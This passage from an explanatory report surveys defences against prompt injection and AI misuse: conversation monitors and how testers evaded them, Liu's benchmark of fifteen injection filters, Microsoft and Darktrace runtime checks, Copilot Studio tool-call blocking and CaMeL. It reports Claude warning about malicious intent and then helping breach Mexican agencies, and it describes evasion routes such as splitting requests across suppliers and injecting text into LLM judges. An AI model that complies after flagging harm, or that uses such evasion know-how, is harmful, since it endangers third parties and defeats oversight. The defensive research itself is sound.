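The new system was better in both settings, but it still missed about a third of attacks in the larger one. A false-positive rate of 1.47% means that about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations included a wrongful refusal. When made more sensitive, the new system caught 85.0% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same detection rate. The new system's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably contains far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack.

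Six testers with full access to the system then spent two months attacking it. They found that changing the vocabulary could spread one attack's requests over several groups, so Brown and colleagues made the system compare each request with a set of related groups. The second check is a language model that reads text written by attackers, so adding it gave them another target for prompt injection. The testers tried this too, and the system caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%.

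Only an AI supplier can compare different customers' accounts, and doing so means using one customer's conversations to interpret another's. A company can apply the method to its own employees and agents. An attacker who divides the work among several suppliers could evade both kinds of check, unless the suppliers share what they find.

### Later cases

OWASP's April 2026 round-up includes a similar case, in which a user turned Claude against others to breach Mexican government agencies. The main source on the breach is research by the Israeli company Gambit Security. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that an unknown user told Claude to act as a hacker, and that the activity began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Claw Times reports that about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data were exposed. OWASP classified the case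 under excessive agency, information disclosure and tool misuse, so a count of prompt injection incidents would omit it.

Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to the news report excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (2026). A monitor of the whole conversation could have used that warning as evidence when judging the later requests, while a check that examined each message separately would have missed it. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Its statement supports the basic story, though the details come from Gambit.

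By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the espionage group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. In one set of cases, criminals stole the keys that companies' software uses to identify itself to an AI supplier, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The supplier sees such requests as coming from a paying customer's account. The customer can more easily recognise that the work is unrelated to its business, if it keeps records of the account's activity and someone reads them.

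## Fifteen input filters tested on the data agents read

A monitor that follows a conversation or an account is designed to detect a hostile user. When an outsider instead hides instructions in an email or web page, an input filter is the company's first chance to stop the attack. In an agent, the filter usually sits between the tools and the model and checks every tool output.

Companies can download many input filters for free, often with impressive published scores. In October 2026, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen of them on the kind of text agents read, such as search results, transaction lists and confirmation messages (*Passing the Test You Trained On*, 2026). One filter caught 95% of the attacks in one well-known test but only 2% in another.

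### How filters reach a verdict

The simplest filter is a list of patterns that match the wording of past attacks, and it flags any text that contains one. These lists are fast and seldom wrong about wording they cover, but they miss paraphrases. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested only the phrase patterns of prompt-shield, an open-source filter, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler ones hidden in outside material. Munirathinam develops prompt-shield, so the tests are not independent, but the results are hardly favorable to it.

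A small trained classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers take a compact language model, give it thousands of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless, and adjust it until the attacks receive high scores. For a new text *x*, the classifier returns a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the filter flags the text if

*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

The threshold *t* is often 0.5 by default, but a company can change it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

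Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier comes in two sizes. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it processes up to 512 tokens at a time, so the software has to split longer documents and check each piece. On a data-centre graphics chip, a check takes about 92 milliseconds with the larger model and 19 with the smaller. Meta limited the classifier to detecting explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. It dropped the original Prompt Guard's label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally because it found the category too broad to be useful.

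A classifier may learn a shortcut, such as treating one suspicious word as proof of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and X. Liu, 2024) introduced a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The open-source classifiers it tested classified fewer than 60% correctly, when guessing would get 50%. One flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

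Li and Liu trained their own filter, now called PIGuard, on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 attacks. To find the shortcuts it had learned, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it misclassified as attacks. They then added 1,000 harmless texts built around those tokens to the training data. This made PIGuard less sensitive to single words, but the filter still had not learned what an agent's tool outputs look like.

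A company can also ask a general language model to act as a judge. The software gives the model the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether that output contains an attempt to have the assistant go beyond the request. In Liu's version, the judge does not write an explanation. The software takes the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its first word and computes

score = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

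The judge is given the user's request, which most classifiers lack. If an employee asks when the caterer will arrive, nothing in her request explains an instruction in a tool output to forward her mailbox. However, a judge needs much more computing for each tool output, because Liu's two judges have 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the fifteen classifiers have between 68 million and 1.5 billion.

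Some newer designs use more than the text of one tool output. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) first finds the passages that most influenced the agent's next action, then has a second model apply written rules to them. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents, the success rate of attacks fell from 22% to 1% or less, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. It averages the difference between activations for forbidden and permitted requests, then measures how strongly a new prompt's activations point in that direction. It missed fewer than 1% of attacks in the paper's tests, but it needs access to the model's internals and mainly concerns what users type. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain,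 2026) analyses the log of an agent's tool calls to find where an attack entered and which actions it affected. It cannot block an action, so it suits investigation better than prevention, and it was trained and tested on synthetic data.

### How Liu built the tests

Counting false alarms requires tool outputs known to contain no attack. Liu obtained them without running an agent. The tests AgentDojo and τ-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu's software made those calls in the simulated environment, with no attack present, and saved the outputs.

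*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 tasks in four settings: office work with email and calendars, a chat service, travel booking and banking. A typical task is to pay a bill or summarise a day's appointments, and the longest require 18 tool calls. The simulated data has marked places where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for all 97 tasks and got 339 harmless outputs.

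For the injected outputs, Liu put attack text in each marked place, repeated the calls and compared each output with the one from the clean run. Any difference meant the attack text had reached the output. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long passages, so the search labelled every output with one particular attack as harmless. Comparing outputs with the clean run avoids this error. With three styles of attack, this method produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

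*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It was designed to test whether agents reliably follow a company's rules, so it contains no attacks. Liu replayed 675 tasks to obtain 1,533 harmless outputs, then produced 584 injected outputs by adding attack text to the retailer's product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. The 62 attack instructions came from another collection, InjecAgent.

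BIPIA, the third test, does not involve agents. It comes from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023). Each model receives a task together with an email, web page, table, news article or programming answer that has an attack inserted at the beginning, middle or end. BIPIA has 50 types of attack with five instructions each, half for training defences and half for testing them. Liu used the email, table and programming tasks, with 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts, and took attacks only from the testing half for the main results.

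The attacks also differ in purpose. AgentDojo's attacks are all meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. Some of BIPIA's only change how the model answers the user's question or add an unrelated task.

### Why Liu fixed the false-positive rate at 1%

Two filters are hard to compare at their default thresholds because one may catch more attacks only because it flags more outputs of every kind. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injected outputs and flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones.

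Liu's 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs come from three runs of the same 339 calls. In each run, the attack text reached 144 outputs and left 195 unchanged. In the clean run, PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 outputs (29.5%). Of these, 39 were among the 195 that the attacks never reached, and 61 were among the 144 that contained attacks in the other runs. PIGuard therefore flagged 42% of those 144 outputs when they were harmless and 73% when they contained an attack, so a flag is fairly weak evidence that an attack is present.

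Liu therefore set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts, then measured how many attacks it caught. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, had already argued for testing at low false-positive rates, because harmless text greatly outnumbers attacks in real use. They used a stricter rate of 0.1%, at which their own classifier caught 65.3% of attacks and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%.

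If one tool output in a thousand contained an attack, and a filter caught 82% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, about one in 13 of its alarms would be correct. For a filter that caught 2% of attacks with the same false-positive rate, it would be about one in 500.

PIGuard seems to rank texts fairly well overall by comparison. Given one injected and one harmless AgentDojo output, it scores the injected one higher about 83% of the time. But it scores some harmless outputs close to the maximum, including a short message confirming a password update, which received 1.00. A threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless messages through also lets almost every attack through.

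### Results on the three tests

The table shows the percentage of attacks that seven of the fifteen filters and the two judges caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Prismor, Sheltron, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs date from 2026.

| Filter or judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
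| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Horizon-Labs was the best filter on both agent tests, but it missed more than 60% of the attacks in BIPIA. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. When Liu tried five other attack styles on AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 7.9% of the attacks and Horizon-Labs caught 87.9%, so the gap between the two filters does not depend on the original three attack styles.

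Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the attacks on each agent test. Meta reports higher detection rates of 97.5% for the larger version and 88.7% for the smaller, also with a 1% false-positive rate. Meta measured these on a private collection of direct jailbreaks, so they don't contradict Liu's results, but a company that relied on them to protect an agent would overestimate its protection. Meta also reports that the larger version prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo while reducing the agent's usefulness by 3%. This is closer to Liu's finding, though it measures prevented attacks rather than flagged outputs.

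The judges did respectably on the agent tests without special training, but the best classifiers did better with a fraction of the computing power. Llama 3.1's training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorised the test. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 69% of the programming attacks that gather information and 61% of those that change something on the computer, but only 1% of attacks that alter the answer to the user's question. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but did not try other questions.

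Most filters were worst at catching the BIPIA attacks that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. For an agent that can pay invoices, missing these attacks matters less than missing an instruction to send money, but a diverted answer is one of the main things that can go wrong with an assistant that only answers questions.

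Liu also calculated how well a filter's position on one test predicts its position on another, using a measure called Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of filters, it checks whether the two tests put them in the same order:

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the filters identically, and 0 means that as many pairs of filters are in the same order as in the opposite order. Fifteen filters make 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo have a correlation of 0.01, which corresponds to 53 pairs in the same order and 52 in the opposite order. A company that used BIPIA to choose between two of these filters would pick the better one for AgentDojo's tasks about half the time.

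The two agent tests have a correlation of 0.28, which means about 67 pairs of filters rank in the same order on both and 38 rank in the opposite order. The correlation between BIPIA and τ-bench is similar, at 0.31. Both correlations could be due to chance, but fifteen filters are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship. False alarms were much more consistent between the agent tests. Filters that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, with a correlation of 0.67.

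### What the filters learned from

PIGuard's training data explains its BIPIA score. In the data its developers published, Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, including emails, tables and programming answers with and without attacks. The data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from the testing half, so the developers had followed the rules. But the attacks in both halves have the same style and appear in the same kinds of material. PIGuard detected 97.9% of attacks when Liu included both halves, barely more than the 95.1% it detected among attacks absent from its training data.

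This had already made at least one comparison misleading. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. The conclusion was fair given the score, but testing on BIPIA could not show how PIGuard would handle a bank's transaction list.

Liu then tested whether a filter catches an attack more often when the attack's text was in its training data. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. The small difference means little with only nine new instructions, but training on the same text gave no large advantage. Liu concludes that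 a filter works on inputs with the same form as its training examples, such as a whole email or a structured record.

Horizon-Labs fits this explanation because its developers trained it on instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. Liu searched the five relevant public datasets they used and found no attack text from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent, so memorised attacks are unlikely to explain its success. But the search could find only exact copies and would have missed paraphrases.

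Other filters fit this pattern less well. Sheltron was also trained on agent data, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although Meta does not report training it on agent data. One likely reason is that AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much like the direct attacks Meta collected. Liu gives the same reason for Prismor, which was trained on direct attacks and did well on AgentDojo but poorly on the other two tests. Detection therefore depends on the wording of an attack as well as the text around it. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for this kind of check, so the evidence for a general rule is limited.

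An earlier study, Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), supports the broader point. Fomin assembled 105,000 texts from 18 datasets and, according to Liu's summary, found that classifiers score lower on a dataset left out of their training. Fomin merged two of the datasets for this test, and 11 of the resulting 17 contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A classifier trained on such a mixture can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from, but that does not help it classify a company's own email.

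### How false alarms add up

A false alarm can disrupt an agent's whole task. If the filter drops a harmless output, the agent may lack the information it needs to finish, and if the filter stops the agent, a person has to step in. Liu therefore counted a task as blocked if the filter flagged any of its harmless outputs.

The more tool outputs a detector checks during a task, the more likely a false alarm is to block the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs at its default threshold. The 97 tasks have 339 outputs, about 3.5 each, so if errors were independent, PIGuard would block about 70% of tasks (1 − 0.705³·⁵). Liu found that it blocked 59.8%.

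The main reason for the difference is that PIGuard's errors cluster. When it wrongly flags one output, it is more likely to flag others in the same task, perhaps because they have a similar format. Later false alarms in a task do no further damage, since the first has already blocked it. Uneven task lengths also lower the share of tasks blocked a little, because a long task can be blocked only once however many outputs it has. But length can't explain the whole difference, because filters that flagged similar shares of outputs blocked different shares of the same tasks. ProtectAI v2, an older classifier, flagged almost the same share of outputs as PIGuard, 30.1%, and blocked 69.1% of tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but blocked only 53.6% of tasks.

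PIGuard's errors are clustered, so it stops fewer harmless tasks than it would if they were independent, but it still stops six in ten, which makes it unusable. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024. When they put a ProtectAI classifier in front of an agent, its false positives significantly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

PIGuard did much better on AgentDojo in Wang, Zou and colleagues' tests of AgentWatcher. Their agent completed 71% of the harmless tasks with PIGuard, compared with 73% without a filter. On WASP, a test with web pages, however, PIGuard reduced the share of completed tasks from 99% to 8%. The AgentDojo result is hard to reconcile with Liu's unless the filter received the text in a different form or the agent could continue after the filter flagged something. A company should therefore test a filter in the position where it will run.

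The form of the text can greatly change a filter's false-positive rate. AgentDojo's tool outputs label each value, for example as a date or a sender. When Liu removed these labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. Sheltron's filter accepts a tag that states where a text came from. Correctly labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results reduced the filter's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they did not make a poor detector effective. Even without the labels, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

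Giving a classifier more information can also increase its false positives. Sheltron's filter has an undocumented slot for the user's request. When Liu filled it, the share of harmless τ-bench outputs that the filter flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

The newest filters show that false alarms need not be this common. At their default thresholds, Horizon-Labs and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, and Wolf Defender flagged 0.9%. False-positive rates on ordinary prose would not have predicted the rates on agent data. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's outputs, so a company that tested it on its mail archive would have greatly underestimated how often it would raise false alarms on a customer database.

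Zero flags in 339 outputs still leave room for a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%, and longer tasks are less forgiving. To block no more than 5% of harmless tasks with 20 outputs each, a filter with independent errors would need a false-positive rate of

1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%.

A company would have to check several thousand of its own harmless outputs to measure a rate that low with any confidence.

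### Limits of the study

All the attacks in Liu's study are fixed texts from public collections. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular filter lower its detection rate, so Liu's detection figures are best read as upper limits.

The thresholds also favour the filters, because Liu set each one using the same harmless texts that measured the false-positive rate. A company has to choose its threshold before it knows what will arrive. On AgentDojo, the threshold depends on very few texts, because the 585 harmless outputs are three copies of the same 195, and 1% of them is about two different outputs. This probably explains why the Llama judge's detection rate of 55.3% has an uncertainty range of 26.6% to 75.2%, which Liu attributes to a few harmless outputs with high scores. PIGuard's range on the same test is 0.0% to 4.4%, so the small number of texts does not explain its poor result.

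τ-bench had no place for an attack until Liu added one. Product names are a reasonable choice, but customer reviews or messages from sellers could have favoured different filters. Horizon-Labs's score of 100% therefore applies to one kind of hiding place, with 62 instructions from a single collection.

Both agent tests use tidy, invented records, whereas real web pages and documents are messier. Liu expects the percentages to change in real use, but expects the same filters to still raise too many alarms and those built for agents to still do best. The study covers only filters that anyone can download, sometimes after accepting a licence. It leaves out commercial services, including the Microsoft classifier that EchoLeak got past, and detectors that companies such as Uber run for themselves.

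Liu used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. The code and scores are public, so other researchers can repeat the measurements.

### Why companies still use filters

A filter is one of the easiest defences to add. Jacob and colleagues call such detectors "plug-and-play" because they work with an existing model and require no retraining. A company that rents its model usually can't change how the model treats instructions, but it can check each tool output before the model reads it. A small classifier adds a fraction of a second per check, which few users would notice in a task that takes minutes.

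An imperfect filter can still stop many attacks. Suppose a model follows 10% of hostile texts, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in PromptArmor's test, and a filter catches 82% before the model reads them. If the two fail independently, 1.8% of attempts succeed. An attacker who made ten separate attempts would have a 17% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 65% without the filter. The real benefit is probably smaller, since the model may also be more likely to follow a text that looks natural enough to pass the filter.

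Where the company puts the filter affects how well it works. Jacob and colleagues point out that a filter run by the model's supplier also has to check ordinary chat, which rarely contains an injection but can trigger many false alarms. A filter that checks only tool outputs skips that chat, but it misses attacks that arrive through the user, as SearchLeak's did when an employee clicked a link.

A company can also choose a milder response to a flag than stopping the task. Sheltron describes its filter as a signal for policy and approval systems, and says the software must still enforce permissions at the point where the agent acts. If the filter flags the caterer's email, for example, the assistant could still read out the arrival time but need the employee's approval before it sends anything. She could then dismiss a false alarm with one click, so the company could set a lower threshold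 that catches more attacks. If the filter missed an attack, the assistant would still have only the permissions the company had given it.

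## Prompt monitoring and real-time blocking as Microsoft and Darktrace describe them

An input filter checks one piece of text at a time. Microsoft and Darktrace also sell products that use context, such as who wrote the prompt, which files the assistant opened and which tool it is about to call. Some of these products only raise alerts, while others can stop a tool call before it runs.

### Microsoft's guide to prompt abuse

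In March 2026 Microsoft published a guide to detecting "prompt abuse", its term for inputs written to push an AI system beyond its intended limits. The guide covers indirect prompt injection and two kinds of abuse by users. In a direct prompt override, the user tries to make the system drop its rules. In extractive prompt abuse, the user tries to get private information out of a sensitive file, for example by asking a tool meant only to summarise the file to print all of it.

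A detector can look for the hostile text that overrides and indirect injections put in a prompt, but an extractive request may contain none. The same request for every salary in a file is routine from a payroll manager but alarming from a trainee. The security team has to know who asked and what that person's job involves to tell the two apart.

The guide's categories all describe single inputs. A series of harmless-looking requests, like those in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported, would not clearly fit any of them.

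### A summary slanted by a link

In the guide's main example, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to a news site she trusts. An attacker has added text to the end of the web address, after a # sign. Browsers never send this part of an address, called the fragment, to the website, so the page looks normal. When the analyst asks an AI tool for a summary, the tool puts the full address into the prompt. The model then follows the hidden text and presents the article in a negative light.

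The analyst may base a decision on a misleading summary, even though the tool sends no emails and leaks no files. Microsoft points out that she did nothing unsafe. Microsoft would probably not count a slanted summary as a vulnerability, so a team that relies on CVE records might never hear of the problem.

The guide divides the work of the security team into five steps.

| Step | What the team does in this example | Where the information comes from |
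|---|---|---|
| Gain visibility | Finds out which AI tools employees use and which sensitive files are involved | Surrounding activity |
| Monitor prompts | Logs AI use that involves sensitive data, flags odd behaviour and uses tools that remove hidden fragments | Prompts and surrounding activity |
| Secure access | Blocks unapproved tools and limits which tools and devices can reach company files | Fixed rules |
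| Investigate and respond | Connects AI activity with outside links and opened files, then blocks access or changes permissions | Prompts and surrounding activity |
| Continue oversight | Keeps a list of approved tools, extends the monitoring and trains employees to question AI answers | Prompts and surrounding activity |

For the investigation, Microsoft recommends Sentinel, which collects security records from many products, and the audit logs in Purview, its data protection product. The prompt log would contain the hidden text and the request for a summary. Related records would show the analyst's account, the AI tool she used, the outside link and any files the tool opened. Ordinary web request logs would not contain the hidden text because browsers don't send URL fragments to websites. The original email would contain it, so the team could search other mailboxes for the same link.

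The company has not approved the summariser in the example, which weakens this plan. The safety features in Microsoft's Copilot do not run inside another company's product. Purview's data-loss log covers interactions with sensitive data, which a public news article does not contain. The team would therefore probably notice the use of the unapproved tool first.

Microsoft nevertheless writes that after the monitoring step, "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries", but its guide includes no test that supports this. David C of the NCSC advises companies to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. In SiliconANGLE's *Prompt injection technology in focus for Menlo Security* (2026), Ramin Farassat, chief product officer of a company that sells protection for agents, does not expect any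 such technology to be completely safe.

### Learning normal use

Darktrace builds its monitoring on behavioural analytics. Bali says a security team should be able to determine the user's task, any confidential data in the request, whether the request is risky or breaks company policy, and whether the prompt is unusual compared with earlier prompts to the same agent or model. Darktrace says its product analyses prompts, answers and the model's written reasoning, learns how the organisation normally behaves, and flags departures from that pattern.

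Bali gives no formula, but a very simple detector of this kind could compare today's number of prompts, *x*, with the employee's past average, *μ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number usually varies. An employee who averages 20 prompts a day with a standard deviation of 5, and who sends 60 on Monday, gets a score of 8. A detector that flags every score above 3 would raise an alarm. It would give the same score to a thief who had stolen the employee's password and sent 60 prompts.

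In *A New Security Challenge*, Zoldjalali (2026), a security executive at Darktrace, gives a hypothetical example of a similar false alarm. An employee joins an urgent project. Their use of AI tools jumps almost overnight, and they open unfamiliar documents and query new data sources, which could look like insider theft. But a senior manager had asked for help earlier that day, and the employee's new contacts match the project team. Zoldjalali warns that without such context, prompt monitoring could produce "more noise than insight". Monitoring could also miss a real threat, because a request that looks routine may come from a stolen account.

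Bali cautions that a normal prompt can lead to a high-risk action, so a monitor also has to compare the agent's actions with its past behaviour. Bali considers this harder when agents message each other, because no user takes part and an agent with broad access may pass data to one with less.

Darktrace described a laboratory demonstration in *Beyond the AI Kill Switch*, published on 3 December 2026. A user asked an agent for a list of cloud servers, and the agent called its usual tool through its usual account. Only the time of the call was unusual. Darktrace's software detected this and disabled the account's role, so the next request for the list failed. The rest of the agent kept running, which Darktrace presents as an advantage over shutting the whole agent down.

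Both requests in the demonstration were harmless, however, so the system can also interrupt legitimate work done at an odd hour. The software reacted after the first call had succeeded, which would be too late if an attacker needed only one. Darktrace notes that disabling a role may also cut off other tools that share it.

In a second test, the software gave a routine request a score of 0 and a request to override safeguards and shut down servers a score of 99. Openly hostile wording is the easiest to detect, so these two results are little evidence of how the product would handle a subtle attack.

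### Logs and failed tool calls

David C treats monitoring as part of a system's design. Developers should work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want, and what normal operation looks like. They can then choose which inputs, outputs and tool calls to log.

His advice to investigate failed tool calls assumes that attackers need practice. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average number of failures before the first success is

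(1 − *p*) / *p*.

At a success rate of 10%, an attacker would fail nine times on average before the first success. Not every failure produces a failed tool call, because the model often ignores the hostile text. In those cases, only a log of the model's input records the attempt.

A failed call appears in the log when the model follows the attacker's instructions but another program blocks the action. For example, the catering assistant might try to email a stranger, and the mail program might reject the address because the company allows only internal ones. Without that rule, the email would go out and look much like any other in the log. Fixed limits on an agent also make its logs more useful.

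Tool calls also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired password or an incorrectly formatted date. A refusal for lack of permission is a stronger sign of an attack than a timeout, and several such refusals after the agent has read the same outside document are an even stronger sign.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

Microsoft says that agents companies build in its Copilot Studio have built-in protection against direct and indirect injection. A company can also add an outside service that checks each tool call before it runs. This service can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or the company's own program. According to Microsoft's prerelease documentation, the outside check covers only agents in which a model chooses the tools, not older "classic" agents.

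Whenever an agent is about to call a tool, Copilot Studio sends the service the user's latest message, recent conversation and the outputs of earlier tools. It also sends the name of the proposed tool, its exact inputs, the agent's stated reason for choosing that tool, and details that identify the agent and the user. The service replies with a decision to allow or block the call.

In an example from Microsoft's instructions for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. An earlier tool has returned the customer's address, and the agent proposes an email to that address with a BCC to an outsider. The service blocks the call and gives the BCC address as the reason. A check of the user's message alone would have found nothing wrong.

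When Defender blocks a call, it also notifies the user and raises an alert, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. The security team sees the alert in the Defender portal only if the company has connected Defender to its Microsoft 365 records. Defender still blocks suspicious calls without that connection.

The service has one second to answer. If it misses the deadline, the agent goes ahead with the call. Microsoft also describes a setting that lets an administrator block the request when the service is late or returns an error, with "allow" as the default. But in a note on the same page, Microsoft says the agent proceeds when the answer is late, without mentioning the setting. A company that chooses "block" should therefore test the setting by making its service respond too slowly.

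Late answers matter more in long tasks. If a service missed the deadline in 1% of checks, independently of each other, a task with twenty tool calls would have an 18% chance of including at least one unchecked call. Blocking calls when the service doesn't answer in time prevents this, but an outage at the service would stop every agent that depends on it. That may be acceptable for an agent that pays invoices but excessive for one that only looks up lunch menus.

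Services that receive the same information may use different parts of it. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the company's product examines only the tool's name and inputs and ignores the conversation. It could catch the hidden copy if the customer had a rule against outside addresses, but it could not check whether the user had asked for the copy. Copilot Studio accepts only a decision to allow or block, so when a rule would normally mask sensitive data, the product can only report the problem and let the call through.

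Microsoft (2026) illustrates Defender's checks with three scenarios. In the first, an outsider sends an invoice-processing agent an email with hidden instructions to search company documents and send back the results. Defender blocks the search before it begins. In the second, an employee edits a shared document so that an agent reads a confidential file and tries to email it to an outside address. Defender blocks the email, but only after the agent has read the file. In the third, an attacker questions a public chatbot about its abilities, and Defender blocks the resulting tool calls. Microsoft says the scenarios were inspired by observed and emerging techniques, but they do not measure how often Defender succeeds.

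If a service uses a language model to decide what to block, an attacker can try to mislead that model too, as testers did with Brown and colleagues' monitor.

Microsoft is extending the method to agents on employees' own computers, such as coding assistants. It describes a preview version that runs checks when the user submits a prompt, before a tool call, and after the tool responds. Checking the response lets Defender find an injection before the agent acts on it. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists four supported products as of November and recommends trying the feature on a few devices first. If an agent does not give Defender access at these points, Defender can inspect the agent's network requests instead.

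Microsoft has also announced broader controls that will assess each agent's risk and can stop the agent from making changes, require a person to intervene, or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*).

### Fixed limits and CaMeL

All of these checks, unlike the fixed limits that David C prefers, depend on judging whether a request is hostile. The simplest fixed limit is to withhold a tool, such as the ability to send email, but then employees can't use the assistant for that task.

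CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent use powerful tools under stricter rules. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program with the necessary tool calls. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

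For the catering question, the privileged model would write a program that finds the caterer's latest email, uses the quarantined model to extract the arrival time, and adds it to the calendar. If the email also contained an instruction to forward the mailbox, the quarantined model might follow it, but could do no more than return a wrong arrival time. The privileged model never reads the email, so nothing in the email can add a forwarding step to the program.

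*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan that comes from the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect whether the agent takes an existing branch of the plan, such as "if the caterer is late, tell the team", but it can't add a new one. The guarantee holds however persuasive the hostile text is, whereas a detector has to recognise each new wording.

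An attacker can still change data within a valid plan. If the program sends a report to an address it finds in an email, a hostile email could supply the attacker's address. CaMeL's policies guard against this by, for example, blocking the program from sending private data to someone who has no right to read it. The policies cannot verify that the data itself is correct, such as the time a caterer gives in an email.

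CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it would not stop a dishonest employee and would offer little protection if an outsider's text arrived as the user's own, as it did in SearchLeak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies another gap in how CaMeL tracks data. When a program skips a branch, the skip can reveal something about the data behind that choice, but CaMeL does not mark the result as depending on that data.

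The agent completes fewer tasks with this protection. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences and lost comparatively little usefulness. Tasks are hardest when the plan depends on text the privileged model cannot read. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to do everything on the caterer's checklist, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it can't read them. *The LLMbda Calculus* calls the division into two models a rigid design choice and notes that Microsoft's FIDES is built the same way.

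### When agents pass work to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection but no additional policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

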